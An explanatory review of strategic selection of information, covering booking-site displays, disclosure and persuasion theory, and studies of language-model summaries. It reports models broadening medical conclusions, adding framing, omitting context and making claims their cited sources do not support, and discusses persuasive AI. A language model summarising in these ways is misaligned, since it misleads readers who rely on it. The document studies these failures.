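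She can remedy this by demanding positive evidence that the fault is absent, listing {balcony, sea view, quiet} instead of {balcony, sea view}. This requires the site to have information about noise and room to display it. Each fault she wants to exclude takes up another place on the display, so if ten attributes fit and she wants two features, she can ask for evidence about at most eight faults.

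The remedy also changes which hotels she misses. It protects her from noisy hotels, but she will reject any quiet hotel that nobody has described as quiet.

### How much experience a longer list needs

In the four-hotel example, k = 2 did better than k = 1. But longer entries need more past cases, and Nair and colleagues describe the trade-off by splitting the traveller's error rate into two parts:

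ε(ĥ) = ε(h*) + [ε(ĥ) − ε(h*)]

Here ĥ is the rule she learns, and h* is the best possible rule for the same k. The first part, ε(h*), is the approximation error, the share of hotels that even the best list of that size would get wrong. The second part is the estimation error, the additional mistakes she makes because she has seen only some of the hotels.

By Theorem 5.4, the approximation error is zero if k is at least as large as the induced complexity of her tastes. Someone who wants a balcony and a sea view together needs k = 2, and gains nothing in principle from k = 3. If she chooses k = 1, some errors will remain no matter how many hotels she visits, assuming every possible hotel can turn up.

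Theorem 5.9 limits the estimation error to about √(N/m), leaving out constants and logarithms. Here m is the number of past hotels, and N = q! / (k! (q − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k of the q attributes. To keep the same limit as N grows, the number of past hotels has to grow roughly in proportion.

Nair and colleagues do not give the constant, so their theorem doesn't say how many hotels are enough. For tastes that meet the realizability condition, a standard counting argument can supply a figure. Each of the N combinations is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^N possible lists. To be 95 per cent sure that a list with no past errors will be wrong about fewer than one hotel in ten, it suffices to have (N ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.1 past hotels. With 400 attributes, the results are:

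| k | Combinations to consider | Past hotels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | about 2,800 |
| 2 | 79,800 | about 553,000 |
| 3 | 10,586,800 | about 73 million |

No traveller has stayed in 2,800 hotels, let alone 73 million. These figures cover every set of tastes that a list can express and every mix of hotels, so most people would need far fewer, but they still show how quickly the number of stays needed grows.

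A traveller can reduce the number of past hotels she needs by ruling out attributes before she starts. If she knows that only ten of the 400 could matter to her, the same calculation gives about 100 past hotels for k = 1, 340 for k = 2 and 860 for k = 3. But if something outside those ten makes hotels good or bad, she again faces an approximation error that experience cannot remove.

Computing power is less of a constraint. The algorithm goes through the combinations of attributes in each past hotel, and a hotel with 30 attributes has 30 single attributes, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A phone could handle that for thousands of hotels. At k = 10, each hotel would have about 30 million combinations, but the traveller would run out of past hotels long before k reached 10.

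Nair and colleagues argue that small values of k capture most of the benefit. The best achievable error never increases as k rises, and Lemma 5.7 describes a set of tastes for which each increase in k is supposed to help less than the last. Their chart of this uses 400 attributes, 30 per item, and displays of up to ten. However, the formula in the printed proof counts only the bad items the rule accepts, not the good items it rejects, so the curve is not a reliable guide to actual error rates.

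They conjecture that diminishing returns are common, but some tastes are exceptions. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel only if it has a balcony, a sea view and a pool. One hotel in five has all three, and the others each lack exactly one, with equal numbers lacking each. With k = 1 or k = 2, she can do no better than to reject every hotel, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. With k = 3 she makes no mistakes, so the entire gain comes from the step from k = 2 to k = 3.

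### How the length of the display shifts the advantage

An entry on the list is useless if the display has no room for it, so there is no use in setting k above k2, the largest number of attributes the site can show. Whoever sets k2 therefore limits how demanding the traveller can be. Nair and colleagues conclude that a site can sometimes earn more by restricting itself to shorter displays, even though this leaves it fewer displays to choose from.

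Lemma 5.10 uses the same set of tastes as Lemma 5.7, and its proof reuses the doubtful formula's choice of best rules. Suppose, for example, that a traveller wants a hotel with both a balcony and a sea view. Every hotel has at least one of these, and the hotels with only one are split equally between balcony and view.

| Hotels with both, per 100 | Attributes shown | Traveller's best rule | Correct decisions per 100 | Bookings per 100 |
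|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | Accept only if both appear | 100 | 60 |
| 60 | 1 | Accept "balcony", reject "sea view" | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | Accept only if both appear | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | Reject everything | 90 | 0 |

When 60 hotels in 100 have both attributes, the site gains 20 bookings by showing one attribute instead of two. The traveller can no longer separate the hotels she wants from those with only a balcony, and she does better to accept both groups than to lose the good ones. When only 10 hotels have both, the shorter display makes her give up, and the site loses all its bookings. The site gains from the shorter display if more than a third of the hotels have both attributes, and loses if fewer do.

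Nair and colleagues present the result as a worst case, so it doesn't mean that every short display is a trick. A display may be short because phone screens are small. They also suggest that simple rules are in some sense better for both sides, since such rules take less effort to learn and can bring the site more bookings. In the table, though, the traveller makes fewer correct decisions with the shorter display in both markets. She gains from simplicity only if the effort she saves in learning outweighs the loss of what she can no longer express.

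She doesn't need unusual willpower to stick to these rules. In the second row, 60 of the 80 hotels that display a balcony are good and all those that display a sea view are bad, so even after she has seen the display, it is sensible to accept a balcony and reject a sea view. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein found the same in a closely related game. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) summarises their result as showing that the person being persuaded gains nothing from being able to commit to a rule in advance. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) adds, also from their work, that her best rule involves no randomness.

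Short displays do the most harm to people with unusual requirements. Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair needs a step-free entrance, a lift, a wide bathroom door and a roll-in shower, and the site shows three attributes. A hotel without the shower can display the other three. She must either book some hotels she cannot use or turn down some that would suit her. A traveller who wants only a balcony and a sea view does not have this problem on the same site. Nair and colleagues consider this a question of fairness, because the same choice of k2 protects people with simple tastes and exposes the others.

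Corollary 5.6 covers people whose tastes need larger combinations than the display can hold. If every possible hotel can turn up, no list gives them an error rate of zero. Longer entries can still help them, up to the limit of the display, because the error falls or stays the same as k grows. Both the stated inequality, ε(h*_k) ≤ ε(h*_{k−1}), and its proof support this, although the sentence introducing the result mistakenly describes the error as weakly increasing with k.

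How the site defines attributes matters as much as their number. If it had a single truthful attribute meaning "has all four access features", the wheelchair user would need only k = 1, and the same display would protect her as well as it protects anyone else.

### Systems that select information to help

The list is designed for a site that tries to get every hotel booked, good or bad. If the site is benevolent, the traveller loses nothing by using the same list. For example, with the first k = 2 list, she wrongly accepted a bad hotel with a balcony, a gym and a pool. A benevolent site that knows the list would show her the gym and the pool, which are not a listed pair, so she would reject the hotel.

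She might do better still by inferring more from the site's choices. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that shares the user's aims and highlights up to k features of each case. Their naive reader, unlike one who treats a display as the whole item, fills the gaps with his best guess but ignores why the algorithm picked those features. Their sophisticated reader also treats the choice of features as evidence. In symbols, the naive reader's belief is P(· | X_I) and the sophisticated reader's is P(· | X_I, σ(X) = I), where X_I are the highlighted features and σ is the algorithm's selection policy.

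When a helpful site doesn't mention noise, a sophisticated traveller can take that as good news only if she knows the site's policy on what to mention. A strategic user can choose without knowing the policy because she assumes the worst about the response.

Guo and Spiess find that computing the best policy for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even in simple settings with yes-or-no features. The computation is manageable for naive readers as long as the number of highlighted features is fixed. A policy designed for sophisticated readers can also do arbitrarily badly when naive readers use it. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

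One simulation was based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, each described by 44 features. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss from mistaken judgements by more than half, compared with showing the same features for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than price, because extra information can mislead more than it helps. The readers were mathematical models, so the results don't show how house hunters would behave.

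The gain depends on the algorithm being designed to serve the reader's aims. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could still deceive people by leaving out what matters most. Such a designer could hide the damp in one house and the motorway beside another because the algorithm chooses features separately for each home. If the site had to show the same features for every home, it could not tailor the omissions, and a blank would mean that the home lacked the feature. Nahum and colleagues, whose platform chooses displays to spread demand across holiday homes, use one fixed set of features for all of them. A user who is unsure of a site's aims may therefore prefer a fixed set, even though she could learn more from an honest site that chose features for each home.

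An algorithm can also affect what the user learns. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that repeatedly chooses which features to show a person, who gradually learns how much each one matters. She may badly misjudge an informative feature at first, so showing it can reduce accuracy now but improve her judgement later. In some cases the algorithm always chooses the more informative feature, while in others it does so only if it gives enough weight to the future. Nair and colleagues do not model this kind of influence.

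Even if a good list exists, people may not be able to learn and follow it. The experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* involved a different skill, because participants could change their own behaviour to influence later recommendations. A direct test would show participants a series of past hotels, let a program choose the displays to maximise bookings, and count how often participants came to insist on the right combinations.

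## Economic theories of disclosure and persuasion

About forty years before Nair and colleagues modelled the traveller and the booking site, economists were studying sellers who may leave things out but may not lie. Their best-known result is much more hopeful. If buyers treat silence as bad news, the seller does best to reveal everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each present a version of this argument.

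### Why silence can force full disclosure

Suppose an inspector has given each of 100 hotels a cleanliness score from 1 to 5, with 20 hotels at each score. The booking site can publish a hotel's score or leave it out, but cannot change it. The site can charge more for a room if the traveller thinks the hotel is cleaner.

If the site publishes nothing, the traveller's best guess for any hotel is the average, which is 3. The site then gains by publishing every 4 and 5. Once it does, a missing score can only be a 1, 2 or 3, so she lowers her guess to 2. The site now gains by publishing the 3s, which lowers her guess to 1.5, and then the 2s. Only the 1s are left unpublished, so she knows that a missing score is a 1. Economists call this "unravelling".

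Vague statements don't help the seller either. Grossman imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples and knows how many are in each. If the seller promises on the label that a box holds at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

Milgrom's proof covers any number of facts:

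E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x

Here θ is the product's quality, x is everything the seller knows, and r(x) is what he reports. The right side is the buyer's estimate if he tells her everything. He always has that option, so he reports something else only if it leaves her estimate at least as high. But a buyer who understands how he chooses what to report is correct on average. Since her estimates are never too low, they cannot be too high either, so his report leaves out nothing that would change her estimate.

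Grossman assumed that the seller had no competitors and would never meet his customers again, since such a seller has the most to gain by misleading them. Under these assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, because the seller discloses everything anyway.

### Where the argument fails

The argument that sellers will disclose everything assumes that a seller gains from every small improvement in the buyer's opinion. This is true in Milgrom's model, where the buyer decides how much to buy, and in Grossman's, where a better opinion raises the price. It isn't true when a hotel room has a fixed price and the traveller only decides whether to book.

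Suppose she books any hotel whose cleanliness she expects to be above 2.5. If the site publishes no scores, she expects each hotel to be a 3 and books all 100, including 40 that she would have refused if she had known their scores. The site has no reason to publish even the 5s, because she is already booking those hotels. In another stable outcome, she rejects hotels without a score and the site publishes every 3, 4 and 5. She can secure this better outcome by deciding in advance to book only hotels with a published score of at least 3. This rule is a simple case of the strategic user's list.

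A more serious obstacle arises when the buyer can take in only k of the seller's N facts. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the seller reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw.

Suppose a booking site has two scores for each hotel, one for cleanliness and one for quiet, but has room to show only the higher one. Each score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. When a traveller sees a 5, the hidden score is 2.8 on average, and when she sees a 3, it is 1.8. If she knows this, the site cannot mislead her on average. But however sceptical she is, she cannot tell a hotel with two 5s from one with a 5 and a 1. A summary of 500 reviews has the same problem on a larger scale.

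Unravelling also stops if the buyer does not know how much the seller knows. Milgrom points out that his full-disclosure result assumes the buyer can detect concealment, as though she could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping this assumption by making the number of facts the seller has random and unverifiable, but left the idea for others. In 1985 Ronald Dye published a well-known model with this kind of uncertainty, in which the informed side reveals good news and withholds bad news, since its silence could also mean that it has no news.

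Suppose the inspector has visited only 50 of the 100 hotels, ten at each score, and the traveller can't tell which. The site publishes the 3s, 4s and 5s and withholds the 1s and 2s. The 70 hotels without a score are the 50 that nobody inspected, whose average cleanliness is 3, and 20 dirty ones. Their average is about 2.6, so the site gains by publishing a 3 and hiding a 2. The traveller now takes the dirtiest hotels to be only slightly below average, and thinks the uninspected hotels are worse than they are. If the inspector had visited 90 of the 100, the site could profitably hide only the 1s.

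This failure matters a great deal for machine summaries because their readers rarely know what the source material covered. Someone choosing a hotel who assumed the worst about everything a summary left out would reject nearly every hotel.

Finally, the facts have to be easy to state and verify. Grossman notes that a doctor can readily disclose his medical school, class standing and the number of malpractice suits against him. Explaining his contribution to the study of ulcers might require giving the patient four years of medical training. He could say he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could check such a vague claim.

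Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A car maker may be unable to describe how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers can reasonably distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A booking site could similarly promise to refund any guest kept awake by noise. The traveller would then need to know less about the street, because a site that left out the noise would have to pay for it.

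### Whether people treat silence as bad news

The argument needs buyers who are sceptical enough, even where the seller has room for the facts and buyers know that he has them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment. One participant, the sender, could reveal or withhold private information, and another, the receiver, then had to act on what the sender had revealed. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed about each other.

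Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

The cleanliness scores show why modest credulity is enough to sustain withholding. Suppose travellers guess 2.5 for a hotel with no score. The site withholds the 1s and 2s, whose true average is 1.5, so travellers overestimate these hotels by an average of one point. If they learn to guess 1.5, the site starts publishing the 2s, and the hotels still without a score are all 1s. The new guess is half a point too high, so travellers have to revise it again. They need feedback after each adjustment, and few people book hotels often enough to get it.

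The experiment is good evidence that people can fail to draw the right inference from silence, even in a simple game. Readers of summaries probably find this harder than the participants did, because they may not realise that anything is missing. Senders in the experiment also had to guess how receivers would react, whereas a large site can measure how its readers react.

### Persuading someone who knows the odds

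A perfectly sceptical user can still be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses in advance what kind of information the receiver will get. The receiver knows exactly how and why the sender made this choice, and she updates her beliefs correctly. Kamenica (2019) describes this kind of persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by changing people's incentives or making an action easier.

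Suppose 30 of 100 hotels are good, and the traveller books a hotel only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without further information she books nothing. If the site tells her which hotels are good, she books 30. The site can do better by recommending all 30 good hotels and three sevenths of the 70 bad ones, which is another 30. It now recommends 60 hotels, of which exactly half are good:

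Pr(good | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

She is indifferent at these odds, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. (If she needed slightly better odds, the site could recommend 29 bad hotels instead of 30.) So she books the 60 recommended hotels, although she knows that only 30 are good and that the site designed its recommendations to maximise bookings.

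In the original example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct and must report the full result to a judge. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants despite knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

The traveller gains nothing from this advice. She books the 30 good hotels and avoids the 40 bad ones that the site doesn't recommend, so she is right about 70 in 100. She would also have been right about 70 if she had ignored the site and rejected every hotel. She still gains nothing if her standards are higher. If a bad stay is three times as bad for her as missing a good hotel, she books only when the odds that a hotel is good are at least three to one. The site then recommends 40 hotels, 10 of them bad, and the harm from those 10 cancels the benefit of the 30 good stays.

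Kamenica and Gentzkow find the sender's best policy with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the receiver's belief μ that the hotel is good, and the height shows the sender's payoff, which in this example is 0 below μ = 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The sender can split the prior belief into several beliefs that average back to the prior. Here the sender splits 0.3 into 0.5 for the recommended hotels and 0 for the others, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Splitting lets the sender reach any point on a straight line between two points on the graph. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 0.6 at μ = 0.3, so the traveller books 60 per cent of hotels.

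The site must know how common good hotels are. If it applied the same policy when only 20 in 100 were good, it would recommend those 20 and about 34 bad ones, and a traveller who knew the true share would book none of them. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem through the example of an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know how common guilt is. A large booking site probably knows the share of good hotels better than any traveller does, because it has records of far more stays.

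### Who commits first

Economic theories of disclosure and persuasion differ in which side must commit to a rule before the other acts. Frechette (2017) sorts communication games by whether the sender can commit to a policy and whether the receiver can verify the message. The classification also includes games in which the receiver commits.

| Theory | Who commits to a rule first | What the informed side can do |
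|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nobody | Say anything, true or false |
| Disclosure (Grossman, Milgrom) | Nobody | Withhold facts but not falsify them |
| Bayesian persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | The informed side | Choose what information to produce, then report the result |
| Strategic representation (Nair and colleagues) | The user | Withhold facts but not falsify them |

The order of commitment matters because whoever commits first can make the other side adapt. In the example with 30 good hotels, the site commits first and gets 60 bookings. If the traveller could instead commit first to ignoring all recommendations unless every recommended hotel was good, the site would do best to recommend only the 30 good ones, and she would be right about all 100. She would have to keep her word even if the site recommended 29 good hotels and one bad one, when following the recommendations would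 serve her much better than ignoring them. She would also need some way to check the site's record.

The site's commitment is just as important to its success. If it could secretly change its policy after winning her trust, it would recommend all 100 hotels. She would anticipate this, so its recommendations would not influence her. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender cannot distort or conceal information once it is known.

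Frechette describes an experiment that varies the strength of the sender's commitment. The sender announces a policy, learns the colour of a ball, and can then revise the policy without the receiver's knowledge. The message follows the announced policy with probability ρ and the revised one otherwise.

In the hotel example, the site can get its 60 bookings even if ρ is well below 1. Suppose it recommends every hotel when it can revise. If it announces that it will recommend only good hotels, the traveller sees recommendations for 30 good hotels and, on average, 70 × (1 − ρ) bad ones. At least half of the recommended hotels are good if ρ is at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The site gets no bookings if ρ is below 4/7, and if ρ is above 4/7 it can announce a less honest policy and still get 60.

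### Rules that leave nothing to gain by withholding

The receiver can also commit to a rule that removes the incentive to hide anything. Krishnaswamy and colleagues look for such rules for a lender or college that judges applicants. Nair and colleagues contrast this with their own aim of helping the user choose well even though the system still withholds information.

A points system shows how such a rule can work. Suppose a college gives between 0 and 10 points for each test result, counts a missing result as 0, and admits anyone with at least 25 points. Leaving out a result can never raise an applicant's total, so she may as well report everything. Like Grossman's sceptical buyer, the college treats a missing result as the worst possible one, but by a published rule instead of by inference. It will therefore turn away some good applicants who did not take every test.

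Krishnaswamy and colleagues report that their methods did better on real data sets than standard classifiers that ignore strategic withholding. A traveller cannot copy the college's rule, though, because a booking site doesn't have room to report everything.

### What selected anecdotes do to a careful reader

A site often illustrates a hotel with one guest's story. *Communicating with Anecdotes* models a sender who passes on a true anecdote and cannot commit to a method of choosing it. The sender wants to sway the receiver but is also worse off if the receiver is poorly informed. The bias in the sender's choice of anecdote depends on how far their preferences differ, and even a small difference can produce a large bias.

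A receiver who reasons correctly expects the bias and corrects for it, so the sender fails to move her decision in its favour. She still loses precision, because extreme anecdotes are a poor guide to the typical case and her correction cannot restore the information a more representative anecdote would have given her.

Suppose 200 guests rate a hotel, and their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The middle rating is typically within about 0.1 points of the hotel's true average, while the highest is about 2.7 points above the true average. A traveller who knows that the site always shows the highest rating can subtract 2.7, so the site gains nothing by showing it. But her estimate will still typically be off by about 0.4 points, because it depends on how enthusiastic one unusual guest was. That error is about four times as large as it would be if the site had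 shown her the middle rating.

### Selection that serves the user

Selecting which information to show people is not harmful in itself. Nahum and colleagues study a platform that hides some attributes of holiday homes so that people don't all apply for the same few. The platform cannot observe how much each person values a home, so it cannot maximise their welfare directly. Instead, it learns from people's choices and favours displays that spread those choices out. Nahum and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, less crowding makes people better off.

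In one set of simulations, methods that only predicted what users would choose were prone to harmful crowding. A platform can therefore serve its users badly even without a conflict of interest, if it considers each person's choice separately and ignores competition between users.

### Applying the theories to language models

A generated summary fits none of these models exactly. It may contain false statements, which Grossman and Milgrom exclude. Kamenica and Gentzkow require readers to know the policy behind a message, and readers of a generated summary don't. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a page on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, connects their model to concerns about persuasive AI. It also raises the objection that the model needs a list of every possible state of the world, which is practically impossible to make in most cases. Listing the states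 is easy when a defendant is either guilty or innocent, but much harder for an assistant that answers questions about anything.

Persuasion can also work by influencing what people recall. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) models a politician who can either disclose his private evidence or trigger selective recall, for instance with an emotional story that brings certain memories to a voter's mind. The voter sees which he chose and, if he did not disclose, takes that into account. The model assumes that he cannot do both, because a statistical argument and an emotional story are hard to combine in one message. This assumption seems less likely to hold for a generated summary, which can put an accurate figure next to one guest's story about a ruined honeymoon.

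Commitment is also uncertain for language models. A company that gives a model the same instructions for millions of summaries follows something like a fixed policy, which outsiders could estimate by comparing many summaries with their sources. But the company can change the instructions without telling anyone, much as the sender in Frechette's experiment can secretly revise an announced policy.

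## Comparisons of machine summaries with their sources

Anyone who has a summary and its source can compare them without knowing the summariser's motives. Researchers have done this for thousands of texts, including summaries of medical papers, chatbots' answers about the news, and the paragraphs that Google shows above its search results. They found distortions in many, but the share depends heavily on what they counted as a distortion.

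### How researchers make the comparison

In human coding, people read both texts and mark each one by written rules, such as whether it recommends a treatment. A second person marks some of the same texts, to check that the result doesn't depend on who applies the rules. Researchers usually report the agreement between them as kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 if they agree on every text, and 0.8 if they agree on 90 per cent of texts and would agree on 50 per cent by chance.

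Human coding is slow. Journalists who rated chatbot answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reported that checking a single answer could take hours. Many researchers therefore have language models do the labelling and experts check a sample. This lets them cover thousands of summaries, but the models have biases. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that a model's verdict can depend on the order in which it receives two texts, and that models can favour their own writing. The case that language models have largely solved summarisation rests partly on such verdicts, and partly on evidence that people tend to prefer machine summaries to human ones and that machine summaries contain fewer invented claims.

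Fact-by-fact matching splits a summary into claims and looks for each one in the source. For example, "The hotel has a pool and guests love the breakfast" contains two claims, and the reviews may support only one. Some versions also check whether the source contradicts a claim. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine summaries of scientific papers at several levels of compression. Over 89 per cent of the comparisons showed entailment, meaning that one text followed from the other, and at most 0.4 per cent showed a contradiction.

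Those figures are less reassuring than they look, because a claim can go far beyond its source without contradicting it. For example, if a trial found that a drug helped teenagers for 26 weeks, the summary "the drug works" is consistent with that finding but overstates it.

### Scientific conclusions that become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, used human coding to look for this kind of exaggeration. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. 4,300 condensed 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 condensed 100 full medical articles. They started with four models, including GPT-4 Turbo, in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025.

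The coders counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarized this as dulaglutide being "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. That sentence omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

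Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, for the six models that received all three versions of the request.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
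| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Only 80 of the abstracts had a narrow conclusion that a model could broaden. When asked to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA broadened 73 of them, DeepSeek broadened 67, ChatGPT-4o broadened 61, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8.

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Over all the models, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The frequency of broad conclusions rose by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, ChatGPT-4o's broad summaries rose from 65 to 80 per cent, an increase of less than a quarter, while the odds more than doubled, from about 1.9 to 4.

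Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they say this explanation is untested. They tried only one wording, so a differently worded request for accuracy might work.

The machine summaries of full articles were compared with expert summaries of medical papers from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the papers to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the machine summaries as for the expert summaries. Journal Watch sets a high standard, though, because specialists write it for other specialists, and a university press office might do no better than the models.

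The evidence that language models exaggerate science comes mostly from medical texts. Almost the entire net increase among the four older models came from the medical abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models on medical texts only. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so the models had little left to broaden.

The measure also counts harmless and serious changes equally. One abstract stated that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT changed this to "does not significantly increase" them. That counts as a broader conclusion, like the dulaglutide claim. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader conclusions appeared in the original texts, not whether the evidence justified them.

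### Framing in news summaries

A summary can keep to the facts and still change how readers see them. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give the example of an article about mislabelled meat. The human-written summary said a study had found that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One model's summary began "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal".

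The data set contains 15,499 summaries by 27 models, from small early ones such as BART and GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each summary condenses a BBC news article from a collection whose human-written summaries are one sentence long. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning it presents the event through a recognisable interpretation. An expert labelled 320 summaries by hand, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement between the experts' labels and the models' labels (κ) was about 0.62.

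This is decent agreement but leaves many mistakes, so Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for them. The experts agreed with 77.8 per cent of the "framed" verdicts, and they judged 16.3 per cent of the "not framed" summaries to be framed after all. If the models call a share p of the summaries framed, the corrected rate is:

FR = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

If the models classify half of a set as framed, the corrected rate is about 47 per cent. The correction formula can only give rates from 16.3 to 77.8 per cent, and it reduces the differences between systems by more than a third.

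Even so, the larger models often had higher rates than human writers. Nearly all of them exceeded the human rate of about 53 per cent in political news, and many exceeded the human rate of 31 per cent in health and science. Models with extra training on this collection had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it. Whoever trains a model can therefore influence how much interpretation goes into its summaries.

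The comparison with human writers is less reliable than the comparison between models. The experts labelled only machine summaries, so the correction may not work for human writing. The judges also looked for framing in the summary rather than for a change from the article. If the BBC article itself described a scandal, the model's summary was faithful and the neutral human summary changed the tone.

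### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The EBU and BBC study used human judgement on a much larger scale. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
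|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% and 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% and 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% and 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% and 17% |
| Opinions added to the broadcaster's reporting | 6% | 2% and 15% |

The 45 per cent often quoted in news reports includes answers with sourcing problems, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, and it includes giving no link at all. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent or fewer for each of the other assistants. The test may have caused some of these problems. The EBU suggests that, when asked for a particular broadcaster's reporting, Gemini may have named the broadcaster without using its articles.

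The ratings for missing context come closest to measuring omission. In one example, ChatGPT told VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Every number in the answer appears in the source, but the answer omits the source's explanation that researchers had recorded 219 events and had enough information to investigate only 29. The answer makes climate change look like a factor in 11 per cent of the events, although it was a factor in 86 per cent of those investigated.

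Copilot's answers had the highest rate of problems with context, at 23 per cent, probably because they were the shortest. One answer drew on an article about a radio debate but gave only one side's view.

When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. Readers of summaries can make the same mistake of treating missing information as a denial.

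The broadcasters have an interest in the results, because they compete with the assistants for readers and want more control over how the assistants use their work. The percentages are harder to verify than the examples. The journalists had to decide for themselves what made a problem "significant", and the EBU acknowledges that differences in their standards probably explain some of the spread between broadcasters.

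### Google's AI Overviews, claim by claim

AI Overviews are the generated answers that Google shows above its search results. At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested them with SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. A program typed each question into Google, captured the overview, and collected the passages that the overview cited. GPT-5 then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

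The later round, in early 2026, tested overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 model, and Oumi was able to assess 1,609 of them. About 91 per cent gave the right answer. Of all the overviews assessed, 39 per cent were right and had support for every claim, while 52 per cent were right but had at least one unsupported claim. The cited passages supported 67 per cent of all 4,876 claims.

An "unsupported" claim may still be true. If an overview correctly gives the year a bridge opened and also names the architect, but the cited passage gives only the year, the architect's name is unsupported even if it is right. Webb concedes that Gemini may have used other parts of the page, or sources that Google did not list. But a reader who follows the link can't confirm what she read, and according to the New York Times text reproduced in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, this makes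 the overviews difficult to check.

Google objected that people don't normally search for SimpleQA questions and that some of the answers in the set are wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* quotes Google as saying the study has "serious holes". The first objection is a good reason not to apply the 91 per cent to everyday searches, which may be easier or may have no single right answer. Oumi checked its support judge by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, and it sells tools for building such judges.

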